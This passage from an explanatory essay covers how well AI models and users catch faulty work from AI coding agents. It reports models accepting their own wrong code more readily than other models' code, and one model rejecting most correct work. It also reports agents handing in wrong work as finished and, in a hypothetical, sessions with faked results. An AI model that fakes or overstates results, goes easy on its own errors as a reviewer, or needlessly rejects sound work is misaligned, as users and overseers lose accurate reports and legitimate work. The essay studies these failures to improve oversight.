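Claude Opus 5.5 was the best of the ten and still accepted 77% of the wrong work. GPT-6 Astra accepted less of it, but only because it rejected most work, including more than half of the correct work. If an agent hands over 100 pieces of work and 20 are wrong, Opus 5.5 would reject about 5 of the 20 wrong pieces and about 6 of the 80 correct ones. Astra would reject about 12 wrong pieces and about 47 correct ones, leaving a person to sort through about 59 rejections, four fifths of them mistaken.

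The last column shows that Astra judged both versions correctly in only 8.6% of pairs. If its verdicts on the two versions had been independent, it would have done so in about 25% of pairs, so it must usually have given both versions the same verdict. This suggests that it was responding more to something the versions shared, such as the wording of the request, than to the difference that made one of them wrong.

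These were unusually hard cases. An agent had submitted each wrong version as finished, typically after running its own tests, so the easy mistakes were already gone. The 77% figure therefore doesn't show how often Opus 5.5 would accept faulty code in general. Some of the "wrong" code may also have been a fair reading of an unclear request. Models wrote the requests from the hidden tests, and although three kinds of model checked them, no person has reviewed them yet. When four models wrote tests from the requests alone, between 44% and 70% of their test suites rejected the correct human solution. Either the models write poor tests or the requests are ambiguous, and both problems would make reviewing harder.

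Opus 5.5 accepted 92% of the correct work and 77% of the incorrect work, a gap of 15 percentage points. The gap was 23 points for the programmers who judged assertions. The tasks differ, but an AI reviewer of this kind is no replacement for an expert who knows the project well.

Models also accepted their own wrong versions more often than other models' wrong versions. Opus 5.5 accepted 91% of its own and 75% of other models'. GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 each accepted 68% to 82% of their own and 37% to 52% of other models'. A vibe coder who asks the agent that built her site to check it is therefore using one of the worst reviewers available, and a model from another company should do somewhat better.

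After each failed request, Cuadron and Gupta told the agent only that verification had failed and let it try once more. This helped much more than an outside reviewer did. Average completion rose from 51% to 59%, and a repaired mistake did no further harm to later requests. For two of the models, naming the failing tests once helped about as much as repeating the bare message for three rounds. This is one of the few measurements of how much a precise complaint helps compared with "it doesn't work". The messages don't have to be very reliable, since about 98% of needless repairs left the work still passing when the researchers rejected correct work at random.

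Cuadron and Gupta point out that anyone who runs the code can tell that something is wrong without knowing what. This is encouraging for lay users, because even a vague complaint about a visible fault is worth making. But in the experiment, hidden tests detected the faults, and they caught every one they covered. The physiotherapist can't report that something is wrong when strangers can download her patient list, because she can't see the fault.

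### Proposals for reporting flaws

Software companies have long had procedures for receiving reports of security holes from outsiders, and some researchers want the same for AI. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard report for flaws, disclosure programmes run by developers that protect good-faith researchers from legal action, and a shared body that would pass reports on to every company whose systems might have the same flaw.

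A standard report would mainly help the developer find the cause. In August 2025, Anthropic's engineers had many contradictory complaints because each fault caused different symptoms on different platforms. A form with fields for the model, the product, the time and an example would have made it easier to see that the bad answers clustered on certain servers. An expert who probes a system without permission may keep quiet about a flaw unless they have legal protection. Sharing reports between companies matters most when a flaw comes from a training method they all use.

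All of this helps only people who already know that something is wrong, and they are disproportionately experts. Helping them can still be valuable. At Moltbook, for example, two sets of security researchers found the open database, so its users did not have to.

Anthropic's remedies after the two episodes rely less on users. In 2025 it promised to run quality tests continuously on its live systems and to build tools for investigating complaints while preserving privacy. In 2026 it promised to have more of its staff use the exact version that customers have, test every change to the standing instructions more broadly, and release risky changes gradually. A gradual release makes problems easier to trace, because a rise in complaints among the 5% of users who have the new version is probably due to the change, but it still depends on those users noticing the problem.

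A developer could also measure how much its users miss. Suppose specialists examine 1,000 randomly chosen sessions and find 50 faked results, of which users had reported 2, or 4%. At that rate, 200 reports across all sessions would suggest about 5,000 fakes. But with only 2 reported cases in the sample, the real number could plausibly be anywhere from about 1,500 to 40,000, so a useful estimate would need a much larger sample. The developer would also have to repeat this for each group of users, because a rate measured on programmers is a poor guide to the rate for physiotherapists. The specialists would still miss any fakes they can't recognise.
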